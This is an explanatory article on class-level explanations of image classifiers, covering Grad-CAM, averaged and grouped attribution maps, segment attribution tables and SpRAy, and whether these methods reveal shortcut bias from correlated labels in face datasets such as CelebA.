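# Class-level explanations of image classifiers, and whether they reveal bias from correlated face labels

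## What is a class-level explanation, and how does it differ from explaining one image?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one or more labels, such as "zebra" or "smiling". Most are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and store the result in millions of numbers that nobody can read directly, so researchers have developed methods for explaining what these classifiers do. A *local explanation* describes why a classifier gave one image its score. A *class-level explanation* describes what the classifier treats as evidence for a class, and is built from many images or from the model's own rules. Anyone checking a classifier for bias needs a class-level explanation, since a complaint like "this system judges gender by lipstick" is about its general behaviour.

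A common local explanation for a classifier that labels a photograph of a face "wearing lipstick" is a heatmap laid over the photograph. If the heatmap is brightest over the lips, that is reassuring about this photograph, but it doesn't show whether the mouth usually matters, because the next heatmap may be brightest over the eyes. *FaceX* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) shows heatmaps of six random faces for a gender classifier biased towards lipstick, and the mouth does not stand out consistently across them. *Attention IoU* (Serianni, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares heatmaps with the outlines of facial features over a whole test set, and finds a pattern that no single face could have established. The heatmaps for the lipstick label covered the mouth, as one would expect, but also the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair, in much the same proportions as the heatmaps for the label Male.

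### Scores and labels

A classifier computes a number for each class, called the class score, and then applies a rule to turn the scores into an answer. *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (Shende, Granmo and colleagues, 2025) gives two such rules for the Tsetlin machine, a classifier that votes using AND-rules over yes/no image features. Neural networks commonly use the same two rules. In *single-label* classification, the answer is the class with the highest score. This suits handwritten digits, because a digit can't be both a 3 and an 8. In *multi-label* classification, the answer includes every class with a score above zero. CelebA is a multi-label dataset of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, each with 40 yes/no labels. Suppose a face scores 2.1 for Wearing_Lipstick, 0.4 for Smiling and −3.0 for Eyeglasses.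 The single-label rule returns only Wearing_Lipstick, while the multi-label rule returns both Wearing_Lipstick and Smiling.

When a classifier must choose one class per image, a feature that two classes share doesn't help it choose between them, so training tends to favour features that tell them apart. A classifier that gives forty separate yes/no answers doesn't have to make this choice, so the same patch of cheek can raise the scores for both Smiling and High_Cheekbones without making either answer worse.

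### Attribution maps

The heatmaps above are *attribution maps*, which give each part of an image a number for its influence on a class score. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the most popular method for making them. The method applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a *feature map*, a coarse grid of numbers for how strongly the filter responded at each place. Grad-CAM normally uses the feature maps from the last convolutional layer, where the filters respond to things like object parts and the grid still preserves their positions. For a class *c*, it works as follows.

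1. Run the image through the network and take the raw class score $y^c$, before the step (softmax) that turns scores into probabilities.
2. For every cell $(i,j)$ of every feature map $A^k$, compute the gradient of the score, which is the rate at which the score would change if the value in that cell rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over all $Z$ cells of the map. This gives one weight per map, or channel:

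$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together cell by cell, and set every negative total to zero (the function ReLU):

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

For example, suppose two channels have weights 0.5 and −0.2. Over the mouth, their maps have values 4 and 1, so the weighted sum is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. Over the forehead, the values are 1 and 5, so the sum is 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.5, which is set to 0. The final map is bright at the mouth and dark at the forehead.

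Selvaraju and colleagues keep only the positive part because they want the evidence in favour of the class. They reason that negative cells probably belong to other categories in the picture, and the maps located objects less well when those cells were kept. Removing negative cells suits single-label tasks better than yes/no labels. A face without lipstick should get a negative lipstick score, but the standard method doesn't map the evidence for that "no". Serianni and colleagues therefore take the gradient of the score's absolute value, so that the map shows the evidence for either answer.

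The maps have limits that carry over into anything built from them. They are coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mainly used, a map has 14 × 14 cells, so on a picture 224 pixels wide each cell covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels, which is large enough to contain an earring. Sarridis and colleagues suggest enlarging the test images for this reason. The maps also record only location, so a bright patch over the hair does not show whether the network used the hair's colour or its length.

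Grad-CAM maps agree only loosely with a more direct measurement. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of an image, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the result with the Grad-CAM map. The rank correlation averaged 0.254 over 2,510 images, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The earlier methods in the comparison scored between 0.168 and 0.220, so Grad-CAM was an improvement, but its correlation was still weak.

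Another common method, *layer-wise relevance propagation*, starts from the class score and passes it back through the network layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it in proportion to their contributions. Each input pixel ends up with a portion of the score, and the portions add up to roughly the whole. *Shapley values*, also common, come from cooperative game theory and treat the parts of an image as players and the class score as their joint winnings. A part's value is the change in the score when it joins the parts already present, averaged over every order in which the parts could join.

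### From one image to a class

Sarridis and colleagues object that looking through many attribution maps to form an impression is laborious and neither objective nor repeatable. An auditor working this way can also miss rare cues. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, note that about 20% of the horse pictures in one standard training set carried a watermark, which classifiers learned to use. An auditor who draws five of the horse pictures at random has about a one in three chance (0.8 to the fifth power) of seeing no watermark.

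Class-level explanations are usually made by *aggregation*, which combines many local explanations by averaging, ranking, clustering or finding rules. If the model consists of rules that a person can read, the explanation can instead come directly from those rules, without explaining individual images. Shende and colleagues do this for the Tsetlin machine by combining all the rules that vote for a class into a picture, and *Loss-Guided Tsetlin Machines* (2026) shows such pictures for all 40 CelebA labels.

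Authors disagree about what to call class-level explanations. Both Tsetlin machine papers call their pictures "global", which is fair in that the pictures include every pattern the model has learned in favour of the class, even those that a given photograph does not trigger. Sarridis and colleagues write "summary" instead, because they find the distinction between local and global ambiguous for a method that aims at a global explanation by pooling local explanations of single images. Hinns and Martens use "semi-global", because they associate "global" with methods that describe behaviour over an entire dataset at once and tend to miss what happens in only a few images.

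A summary of attribution maps depends on the images used to make it, so different test photographs may produce a different summary of the same classifier. An explanation taken from the model's rules mostly avoids this dependence. The method of Shende and colleagues still depends partly on the training images, because it places each rule on the picture according to how often the rule matched at each position during training.

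### Label correlation

A classifier's *target attribute* is the label it is meant to predict. A *correlated attribute* is another label that occurs with the target attribute more or less often than expected by chance in the dataset. *Label correlation* measures this association on a scale from −1 (the labels always disagree) through 0 (no association) to 1 (they always agree). For yes/no labels, Pearson's r, phi and the Matthews coefficient are the same number.

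An experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues supplies real figures. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 pictures for each from an image search engine. Men appeared in 78% of the doctor pictures and women in 93% of the nurse pictures. For every 100 pictures of each profession, then:

| | Man | Woman | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 78 | 22 | 100 |
| Nurse | 7 | 93 | 100 |
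| Total | 85 | 115 | 200 |

The formula multiplies the two cells where the labels agree, subtracts the product of the two where they disagree, and divides by the square root of the product of the four totals:

$$\frac{78 \times 93 - 22 \times 7}{\sqrt{100 \times 100 \times 85 \times 115}} = \frac{7100}{9887} \approx 0.72$$

If one face label is much rarer than the other, the correlation between them cannot get near 1, however reliable the association is in one direction. Suppose 40 of 100 faces are men's, and five of those men have moustaches, while nobody else does. Everyone with a moustache is a man, yet the correlation between the labels is only 0.28. Serianni and colleagues compute the coefficient between a classifier's *predictions* for two labels, so it reflects the model as well as the data.

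### Association, reliance and explanation

Three claims are easy to confuse: that two labels are associated in the data, that the classifier relies on this association, and that an explanation shows this reliance. *Reliance* is how much changing a feature of the image changes the classifier's score.

The doctor and nurse example supports all three. The 0.72 above measures the association, and the Grad-CAM maps highlighted the person's face and hairstyle. The network also mistook several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. When Selvaraju and colleagues added male nurses and female doctors to the training pictures, keeping the classes the same size, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%. These results are good but indirect evidence of reliance. A direct test would alter the face and hair, leave the coat and stethoscope unchanged, and record the score.

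A pattern can also be associated with an answer in the training data without the classifier relying on it. The clearest case comes from text. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They searched the training data for surface patterns associated with a particular answer. Then they had a language model rewrite sentences to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer, and measured whether the classifier's probability for the associated answer fell. Of ten patterns, the language model BERT relied on nine and its relative RoBERTa on six. One pattern was "always" or "every" in one sentence with "never" or "no" in the other. Its odds ratio was 10.01, meaning that the odds of the associated answer were ten times as high with the pattern as without it, but the test did not show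 that either model relied on it. This negative result is more credible because the rewriting often removed several patterns together, which would tend to exaggerate the effect of any one of them.

*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) offers a looser parallel. It notes that skin tone and hair length are strongly correlated in PPB, a test set of parliamentarians' photographs, so PPB alone cannot separate their effects on gender classification. With synthetic faces that differed in one attribute at a time, changing the skin tone had no consistent effect on errors, while shorter hair increased errors for women. The correlation here is in the test photographs, and the study measures errors rather than scores, but here too a correlation between an attribute and the classifier's results does not establish that the classifier relies on that attribute.

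Part of the reason is that features differ in how easily a network can pick them up. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on pictures in which colour and shape each predicted the label perfectly. They could then recover colour from the network's internal activity almost without error, but shape much less well. Their method measures what information a network holds, which is only indirect evidence of what drives its output. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) varied how predictive a feature was separately from how easy it was to extract, and found that ease can outweigh predictiveness. A high label correlation is therefore only a reason to suspect that a network relies on the correlated feature.

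Explanations can also misrepresent what a classifier relies on. Hinns and Martens point out that a classifier may use a cue consistently while some of its attribution maps fail to mark it. Conversely, two labels can appear to share a cue when they don't, because the maps show only location and the classifier may use different features in the same region for each label.

### Shortcuts and planted bias

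*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *shortcut* as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to harder conditions, such as real-world use. Judging gender by lipstick is an example, since it works on most celebrity photographs but fails on a woman without lipstick. A correlated attribute becomes a shortcut only if the classifier relies on it. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) argues that correlated attributes do harm only when they are easier to learn than the features that define the class.

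With an ordinary dataset, nobody knows in advance which shortcuts a classifier has learned, so there is no known answer to check an explanation against. Experimenters therefore use a *planted bias*, a correlation they deliberately put into the training data. Sarridis and colleagues selected CelebA pictures so that 99% of the women wore lipstick and 99% of the men did not, which gives a label correlation of 0.98 if there are equal numbers of women and men. They then checked how high the lips ranked in the explanation. Hinns and Martens planted a bias by stamping watermarks on photographs of zebras. This method is still imperfect because a network trained on such data may also use other regions. Sarridis and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they assume the network prioritizes the planted region because they lack a solid ground truth.

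## How are the heatmaps of single images averaged into a summary of a class?

The simplest way to combine heatmaps is to average them pixel by pixel. Take the maps of $N$ images, add up the values at each position, and divide by $N$:

$$V(x,y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i(x,y)$$

Here $A_i(x,y)$ is the attribution at position $(x,y)$ in image $i$. If all $N$ images belong to one class, the result is a class-level explanation that looks like an ordinary heatmap.

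### Why the images must line up

Averaging heatmaps position by position is meaningful only if each position shows the same thing in every image. Cropped faces come close to this. In *Bridging the gap in FER*, a study of facial expression recognition, Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues (2025) crop each picture to the face, rotate it until the eyes are level and resize it to 224 × 224 pixels, so the left eye lands in roughly the same place every time. In ordinary photographs, however, a zebra's head may be on the left in one picture and on the right in the next, so the average of many zebra heatmaps tends to be blurry.

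Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, measured how much this matters, using a dataset-level map called AGOP-Global. (AGOP stands for average gradient outer product, a matrix whose diagonal supplies the map.) For each pixel $j$, the method takes the rate at which the score of the predicted class would change if that pixel changed, squares it, and averages the squares over the $n$ training images:

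$$D_j = \frac{g_{1j}^2 + g_{2j}^2 + \dots + g_{nj}^2}{n}$$

Here $g_{ij}$ is that rate of change, or gradient, for pixel $j$ in image $i$. Squaring keeps positive and negative gradients from cancelling. The test images were 8 × 8 pixels, and each contained a four-pixel shape that determined the class. Katakam compared the maps with the shape's true position by intersection over union, which is the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. AGOP-Global scored 0.235 when the shape brightened a fixed set of pixels, against 0.059 for a random map. It scored only 0.080 when the shape moved and rotated from image to image, against 0.061 for a random map. The gradients of single images scored 0.225 on the same moving shapes, so the averaging lost the information.

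Averaging can also help. In another version of the task, the shape stayed in place but multiplied a random background, which made each image's gradients noisy. The average scored 0.337, compared with 0.090 for single-image gradients, because the noise varied between images while the shape's position stayed fixed. But on more realistic pictures, using a ResNet-18 network and rendered 3D scenes, AGOP-Global barely beat a random map (0.149 against 0.130), and its brightest pixel never fell on an object.

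AGOP-Global pools every training image, whatever class the network predicted, so it is not yet a class-level explanation. Katakam leaves class-specific versions to future work.

### Projecting the maps onto a standard face

Even cropped faces turn, tilt and smile. John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar (2021), in *Canonical Saliency Maps*, therefore moved each heatmap onto one standard frontal face before averaging:

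1. Fit a 3D face model to the photograph and to the standard face. This pairs each point in the photograph with the same facial point on the standard face.
2. Cover a small square around a point in the photograph and record how far the classifier's confidence drops.
3. Add this drop to the matching patch of the standard face, and repeat for the other points.
4. Divide the total at each pixel by the number of times a patch covered it.
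5. Average the finished maps over the test images.

The fourth step corrects for the curvature of the face. Points on the sides of a face crowd together in a frontal view, so without the correction those areas would collect too many drops and look too important, while the nose would not look important enough.

John and colleagues tried the method on networks for five tasks, using 22,000 CelebA photographs. The map for head pose was brightest at the nose, the map for expression between the eyebrows, and the map for gender at the corners of the eyes. They suspected that eye make-up explained the gender result and tried a few photographs with and without it. The emphasis on the eye corners was not apparent in the heatmaps of single faces, which varied with pose and lighting. The main pattern in the identity-recognition map appeared after averaging 100 random images, and the map hardly changed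 after 1,000.

They also compared three ways of preparing the images: no alignment, alignment by a few facial landmarks, and projection onto the standard face. For each, they darkened the areas that the averaged map marked as important and measured how much the network's confidence fell. The maps from projected images did best. Because the maps are made by covering parts of the image, they measure the network's reliance on those parts more directly than gradient maps do, although a face with a square missing is unlike any image in the training data.

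The gender map pools men and women, so it summarises the task rather than either class. In *Unveiling the Human-like Similarities of Automatic Facial Expression Recognition*, Gaya-Morey, Ramis-Guarinos and colleagues (2024) separated the classes, producing one heatmap for each of six expressions in each of twelve networks, 72 in all. The 2025 study uses the same procedure of explaining each image, moving the explanations into a common space, and averaging them for each expression. Its maps for happiness and disgust were distinctive, while those for sadness, anger and neutral faces all highlighted the forehead, the eyes and the corners of the lips.

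### Scale and sign

The average also depends on the scale of each heatmap. If the values in one are ten times as large as in another, that image counts ten times as much. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019) point out in *Global Saliency* that attribution methods are designed to compare pixels within one image, so their values may not be comparable between images. They average maps directly if the method has *completeness*, meaning that the pixel values add up to the model's confidence. Other maps need to be rescaled first or reduced to a ranking of their pixels. Even completeness may not be enough when comparing different models. Two networks in the paper had statistically indistinguishable confidence levels but different distributions of attribution, so Pfau and colleagues recommend rescaling for each model.

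The other choice is when to drop the sign. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) uses two formulas for combining the attributions $A_i$ of a feature over $n$ samples:

$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i\right| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |A_i|$$

If the heatmaps are averaged before taking absolute values, positive and negative values cancel. Taking absolute values first keeps every region that counts for or against the label. Suppose the mouth counts as evidence for the label Male on faces with moustaches (+0.4) and against it on faces with lipstick (−0.4). With equal numbers of each, the mouth gets 0 with the first method and 0.4 with the second. An auditor looking for lipstick bias would miss it with the first method.

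### Averaging by named region

Projection works for faces because they all have the same layout, but it can't help with a watermark that appears in a different corner of each photograph. The alternative is to average the heatmaps over a named part of the image, wherever it appears.

Pfau and colleagues did this first for one preselected feature, the ink that doctors draw on skin before a biopsy. They had 12,563 photographs of skin lesions and trained a second network to mark the inked pixels. For each photograph in a validation set, they took the mean attribution over those pixels, then combined the results by diagnosis. Ink appeared in 48% to 76% of the pictures, depending on the diagnosis. They also trained a classifier on a resampled set in which every diagnosis had ink in 66% of its pictures. The variance in ink attribution between diagnoses fell from 0.007 to 0.003, but the drop was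 not statistically significant.

Attribution on ink was highest for melanoma, and possibly for nevi (moles) and seborrheic keratosis, even though ink occurred least often in these three diagnoses in the original data (58%, 48% and 58%). Pfau and colleagues suggest that ink resembles dark skin pigment, but they did not test this. A separate check supports the claim that the original classifier relied on ink. When they replaced everything except the ink with a uniform colour, its prediction stayed the same for 52% of the images. The classifier trained on resampled data switched to "Other" for 79%.

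Hinns and Martens raise two objections to this method. First, a single score, such as 15 for ink, is informative only when compared with the score of the lesion or of another model. Second, the auditor must know in advance which feature to suspect. Their own method, Segment Attribution Tables, scores many regions at once.

A segmentation model first divides each image into named segments, such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark". Each segment $i$ has a mask $M_i$, which is 1 for pixels inside the segment and 0 elsewhere. The segment's score is the mean attribution over its $Z_i$ pixels:

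$$\bar{a}_i = \frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{x,y} (M_i)_{x,y}\, A_{x,y}$$

Hinns and Martens then take the absolute value $|\bar{a}_i|$. Because they average the pixels first, a segment whose pixels have mixed signs scores low, and one whose pixels share a sign scores high. But they take the absolute value before combining the images, so a segment that counts for the class in some images and against it in others still scores high, and the final table does not separate the two roles. They also rank the segments within each image, with rank 1 for the highest score, which reduces the need to put different heatmaps on a common scale.

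Taking the mean rather than the total favours small regions. Lips covering 500 pixels with a mean of 0.4 have a total of 200, while cheeks covering 5,000 pixels with a mean of 0.1 have a total of 500, so the lips rank higher only by the mean. Hinns and Martens also record the total and the size of the segment, so a reader can check both.

The last step averages segment scores across the images of a class, but not every image contains every segment. *Relative aggregation* averages a segment's score over only the images that contain it. *Absolute aggregation* averages over all images and counts a missing segment as zero. Suppose a class has 100 images. All of them show eyes, with a score of 0.3, and 15 carry a watermark, with a score of 0.8. The watermark scores 0.8 under relative aggregation but 0.12 under absolute aggregation, while the eyes score 0.3 under both.

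| Segment | Images containing it | Score when present | Relative aggregation | Absolute aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 15 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 15/100 = 0.12 |
| Eyes | 100 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The two methods rank the watermark and the eyes in opposite orders. Under absolute aggregation, the watermark would need to appear in at least 38 images to rank above the eyes. Relative aggregation measures how much a feature matters where it occurs, while absolute aggregation measures how much it contributes over the class as a whole. Relative aggregation is better for finding a rare shortcut, but it can rank a segment first based on only two or three images, so the number of images should be reported next to the score.

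Averaging ranks can penalize a rare segment more severely. A segment missing from an image is ranked one place below the last segment in that image. If each of the 100 images has ten segments besides the watermark, the watermark ranks 1st in 15 images and 11th in the other 85, for an average of 9.5. If the eyes rank highest of the other ten segments in every image, they average 1.15.

Hinns and Martens applied the method to 100 photographs each of Chihuahuas, fire engines and zebras. For the Chihuahuas, the eyes had the best average rank, and the other top segments were also parts of the face. Six attribution methods largely agreed on the ranking, but Hinns and Martens warn that this agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because all six used the same segments and the same penalty for missing ones. A segment that the segmentation model finds often will therefore tend to rank high under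 any of them.

The summary also depends on the choice of segments. For this experiment, Hinns and Martens asked ChatGPT for twelve regions typical of each class and edited the lists by hand, so a shortcut outside the listed regions gets no row in the table. This is less of a problem for faces, because their parts are known in advance. FaceX ranks fixed regions of the face. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) turns mean attributions per region into rank profiles, and its datasets include CelebA.

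### Networks whose local scores add up exactly

In many modern classifiers, the class score is already an average over places in the image. The last layers of such a network produce a grid of cells, often 7 × 7, with a list of feature values $h_i$ for each cell. *Global average pooling* averages these lists over all $N$ cells. A linear head then multiplies the averaged features by a set of weights $\theta$ for each class and adds a constant $b$, called the bias. (This "bias" is just a number in the network and has nothing to do with dataset bias.) Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, uses the fact that these two steps can change places:

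$$z = \theta^\top\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i\Big) + b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\theta^\top h_i + b\big)$$

The expression in the last bracket is a *local class score*, the score that the head would give to one cell alone. The image's score is exactly the mean of its local scores, so strong evidence in a small area can nearly disappear. For example, if four of 49 cells cover a spider and each scores 12 for "garden spider", while the other 45 each score −0.5, the image scores (48 − 22.5)/49 ≈ 0.52.

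The same arithmetic works for a class. Each region's contribution is the sum of its cells' local scores, divided by 49 and averaged over the images. The contributions of all the regions add up to the average score of the class, without rescaling or ranking. Grad-CAM, applied to the last layer of such a network, gives the same map except that it leaves out $b$, divides by the number of cells, and removes negative values. The removed parts can matter because a class score may depend largely on the constant or on negative evidence.

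Exact addition does not guarantee that the evidence in a cell came from that part of the picture, because by the last layer each cell has received information from a wide area. Karjauv tested this on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by measuring the share of images in which at least one cell outside the boxes drawn around the objects had the correct class as its top-scoring class.

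| Network | Original image | Object masked |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| EfficientNet | 55.3% | 24.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 55.2% | 34.7% |
| Swin | 89.2% | 35.8% |
| MaxViT | 90.3% | 37.9% |

Swin and MaxViT use attention, which passes information between different parts of the image. Their background cells predicted the object's class in about 90% of the original images, but in fewer than 40% after the object was removed. Much of the apparent background evidence had therefore spread from the object. For these networks, a bright background in a class summary is weak evidence that they rely on the background.

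The models could, however, recognize some classes from the background alone. With the ball masked, background cells in Swin, MaxViT and a third transformer still gave "basketball" as the top class in 96% to 98% of the basketball images. Karjauv's inspection of the images suggests that the models relied on the players and the court. Bearskin hats showed the same pattern, apparently because of the military uniforms. An average over all classes would hide these differences between classes.

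Masking can produce false evidence. In ResNet-50, hiding the object sometimes made its class appear *more* often in the background. For garden spiders, the figure rose from 33.3% to 66.7%, as if the network were labelling the web as the spider. Karjauv then used an image generator to remove the spider from one photograph and leave the web intact. The network correctly labelled the web "spider web". When Karjauv put the mask back, the network again labelled parts of the web "garden spider", although there was no spider underneath, so in this photograph at least, the mask caused the change.

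The exact sum also requires a linear head. When Karjauv replaced the head of a ResNet-18 with a three-layer network, accuracy on whole images rose from 70.5% to 71.4%, but the share of object cells with the correct top class fell from 52.8% to 16.3%. The new head may depend on combinations of features that exist only after pooling.

### Which images go into the average

A class-level explanation of the CelebA label Eyeglasses could use faces with glasses, faces without them, or both. Zhang, Bieri and Günther (2024), in *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes*, show how much the results can differ. They compared two versions of a ResNet-50 network that predicts all 40 CelebA labels. One was trained on the data as they are, and the other with more weight on errors where the correct answer was the rarer one for that label. Only 6.5% of the faces have glasses, so an error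 on one of them counted about 14 times as much as an error on a face without glasses.

They kept only the 10,458 of the 19,962 test photographs in which the face looks nearly straight ahead, so that a plain pixel average would make sense. For each label, they averaged the Grad-CAM maps of faces with a predicted "yes" separately from those with a predicted "no". Like Serianni and colleagues, they used the score's absolute value, so the "no" maps show evidence for "no".

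To put a number on each map, they drew a mask $B$ over the part of the image where they expected the evidence to be, such as the eyes for Eyeglasses. *Proportional energy* is the share of the heatmap $A^*$ that falls inside the mask:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,j} B(i,j)\,A^*(i,j)}{\sum_{i,j} A^*(i,j)}$$

A blank heatmap gets $E = 0$. The masks differ in size, so the values in the following table are comparable within a row but not between labels with different masks.

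| Label | Faces with label | Original training: yes | Original training: no | Balanced training: yes | Balanced training: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing Lipstick | 47.0% | 0.406 | 0.374 | 0.458 | 0.446 |
| Male | 41.9% | 0.986 | 0.889 | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| Heavy Makeup | 38.4% | 0.619 | 0.242 | 0.683 | 0.590 |
| Wearing Earrings | 18.7% | 0.701 | 0.126 | 0.686 | 0.403 |
| Wearing Necktie | 7.3% | 0.805 | 0.002 | 0.791 | 0.215 |
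| Eyeglasses | 6.5% | 0.710 | 0.001 | 0.770 | 0.571 |
| Young | 77.9% | 0.330 | 0.962 | 0.734 | 0.900 |

With the original training, the maps for the more common answer showed little regular activation. Many were blank or bright only in the corners. The more common answer is "no" for most labels, but most CelebA faces are labeled Young, and for that label the "yes" map is the poor one. How common an answer is therefore explains the pattern better than whether it is "yes" or "no".

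Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network gives the common answer mainly by default, through the constant $b$. A heatmap of image features cannot show a constant. Zhang and colleagues interpret the bright corners as a substitute for $b$, because the corners contain nothing useful and produce much the same features in the network for every photograph.

Answering "no" by default can be sensible, as it is for a detector that looks for glasses. The originally trained network wrongly reported glasses on only 0.2% of the faces without them, and missed 1.8% of the faces with them. For harder labels, the default caused the network to miss many more faces, including 59.8% of those labelled Oval Face. Balanced training cut this to 28.6% but raised false alarms from 7.7% to 31.9%.

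Grad-CAM also causes some of the blankness. For faces predicted "not bald", Grad-CAM put 0.001 of its energy in the expected region. Two variants that multiply gradients and features cell by cell, instead of averaging the gradients first, put 0.141 and 0.158 there. Their values for bald faces are still much higher (0.784 and 0.699), so the difference between common and rare answers remains, but it is smaller than it appears with Grad-CAM.

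Averaging the maps for "yes" and "no" faces together would obscure the informative ones. If 6.5% of the test faces got a "yes" for Eyeglasses, the average energy over all faces would be about 0.065 × 0.710 + 0.935 × 0.001 ≈ 0.05, which would make the classifier appear to ignore the eyes. But leaving out the "no" faces can hide evidence of bias. In the balanced network, the map for "no earrings" covered more of the face than the map for "earrings". Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network uses signs of gender there, because earrings and gender are correlated in the data, but they did not test this by changing the faces.

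Other ways of selecting the images also matter. Gaya-Morey and colleagues averaged their 2025 maps separately for children, adults and people over 60. The maps were broadly similar, but the nose mattered less in the oldest group's disgust map, and the forehead mattered less for sadness as age rose. All the older faces came from a single dataset, with 114 pictures per expression, so the dataset, rather than age, may explain some of the difference.

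Even a well-chosen set of images can contain more than one pattern. If a network recognises half of a class by the mouth and half by the hair, the averaged heatmap shows both at half strength and doesn't show that they come from different images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) sorted heatmaps into groups before summarising them. It found several patterns in one dataset that a single averaged map did not represent, and these patterns had different error rates.

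## What if a class is recognised in several different ways?

An averaged heatmap describes a class well only if the classifier recognises the class in much the same way every time. Suppose that 20 of 100 horse photographs have a watermark in the bottom left corner, and that the classifier uses the watermark where there is one and the animal everywhere else. The shares of the evidence might be:

| Photographs | Number | Corner | Horse |
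|---|---|---|---|
| With watermark | 20 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Without watermark | 80 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Average of all | 100 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

None of the 100 photographs has the split in the bottom row. A classifier that put 0.18 of its evidence on the corner of every photograph would produce the same average. But erasing the watermarks could make the classifier in the table fail on 20 photographs, while this second classifier might not fail on any.

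The average is even less informative when the evidence also moves around. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the example of a network that recognises some ships by the wheelhouse, others by the sails and others by the bow. The average of its heatmaps highlights the centre of the image, which is not a part of a ship at all. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions.)

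### Sorting the heatmaps into groups

Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed sorting the heatmaps before summarising them. Their method, Spectral Relevance Analysis or SpRAy, has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of the class, using layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink each map to a grid of 20 × 20 cells by adding up the values in each block. This makes the next step faster and more robust. Grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave much the same results.
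3. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it, and look for groups with many links inside them and few links between them.
4. Inspect the groups, looking at the photographs and heatmaps together.

The third step is called spectral clustering. Let $W_{ij}$ be 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ have a link and 0 if they don't, and let $D$ be a diagonal matrix holding each map's number of links. The number of groups can then be read from the eigenvalues of

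$$L = D - W$$

If the maps fall into completely separate groups, $L$ has one eigenvalue of zero for each group. Take six heatmaps, four of which all have links to one another, while the other two have a link only to each other. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 4, 4 and 4, so there are two groups. Real groups usually have a few links between them. Adding one link between the four and the two changes the smallest eigenvalues to 0, 0.49 and 2.43. Only one is now exactly zero, but the largest jump still comes after the second, which again suggests two groups. This jump is the *eigengap*. It becomes harder to see as the groups overlap more. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of $L$, which allows comparisons between classes of different sizes.)

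They applied the method to PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes, and to two classifiers. One was a neural network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the edges in small patches of the image and passes the result to a linear model. For the Fisher vector classifier, the horse heatmaps fell into four groups:

- the horse and its rider
- a watermark in upright (portrait) photographs
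- hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping
- a watermark in wide (landscape) photographs

The watermark was a copyright tag from one online collection of horse pictures. When Lapuschkin and colleagues erased the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". These demonstrations used a few images, but they directly test whether the classifier relied on the tag. The neural network's heatmaps formed a single group, and its output hardly changed when the tag was removed. Accuracy would not have revealed this difference, since the two classifiers had average precisions of 80.5% and 81.6% on horses.

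Grouping the photographs themselves did not isolate the watermark. They sorted by colour and composition, because the tag covers so few pixels.

The same researchers had already found the watermark by looking through heatmaps, so the horse result is less of a discovery than it may seem. The watermark also showed up in the Fisher vector classifier's mean heatmap for horses, which was bright along the bottom and in the bottom left corner because the watermark was always in roughly the same place. The groups further showed that this brightness came from a minority of the photographs.

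The aeroplane class provides better evidence for the method. The neural network takes square images, so the shorter sides of each photograph had padding, which in aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue sky. SpRAy revealed a group of photographs that the network recognised partly by this padding. A manual inspection of heatmaps from all 20 classes had missed this pattern. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

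### The problem of position

Hinns and Martens object that SpRAy groups heatmaps by the location of the evidence rather than its content. A watermark that moves from corner to corner would probably appear as a separate group for each position. They infer this from how the method works and do not test it, but something similar happened in the horse result, where one watermark was split between portrait and landscape photographs. If 20 watermarks were spread evenly over four corners, each group would have only five photographs and would be easy to dismiss as noise.

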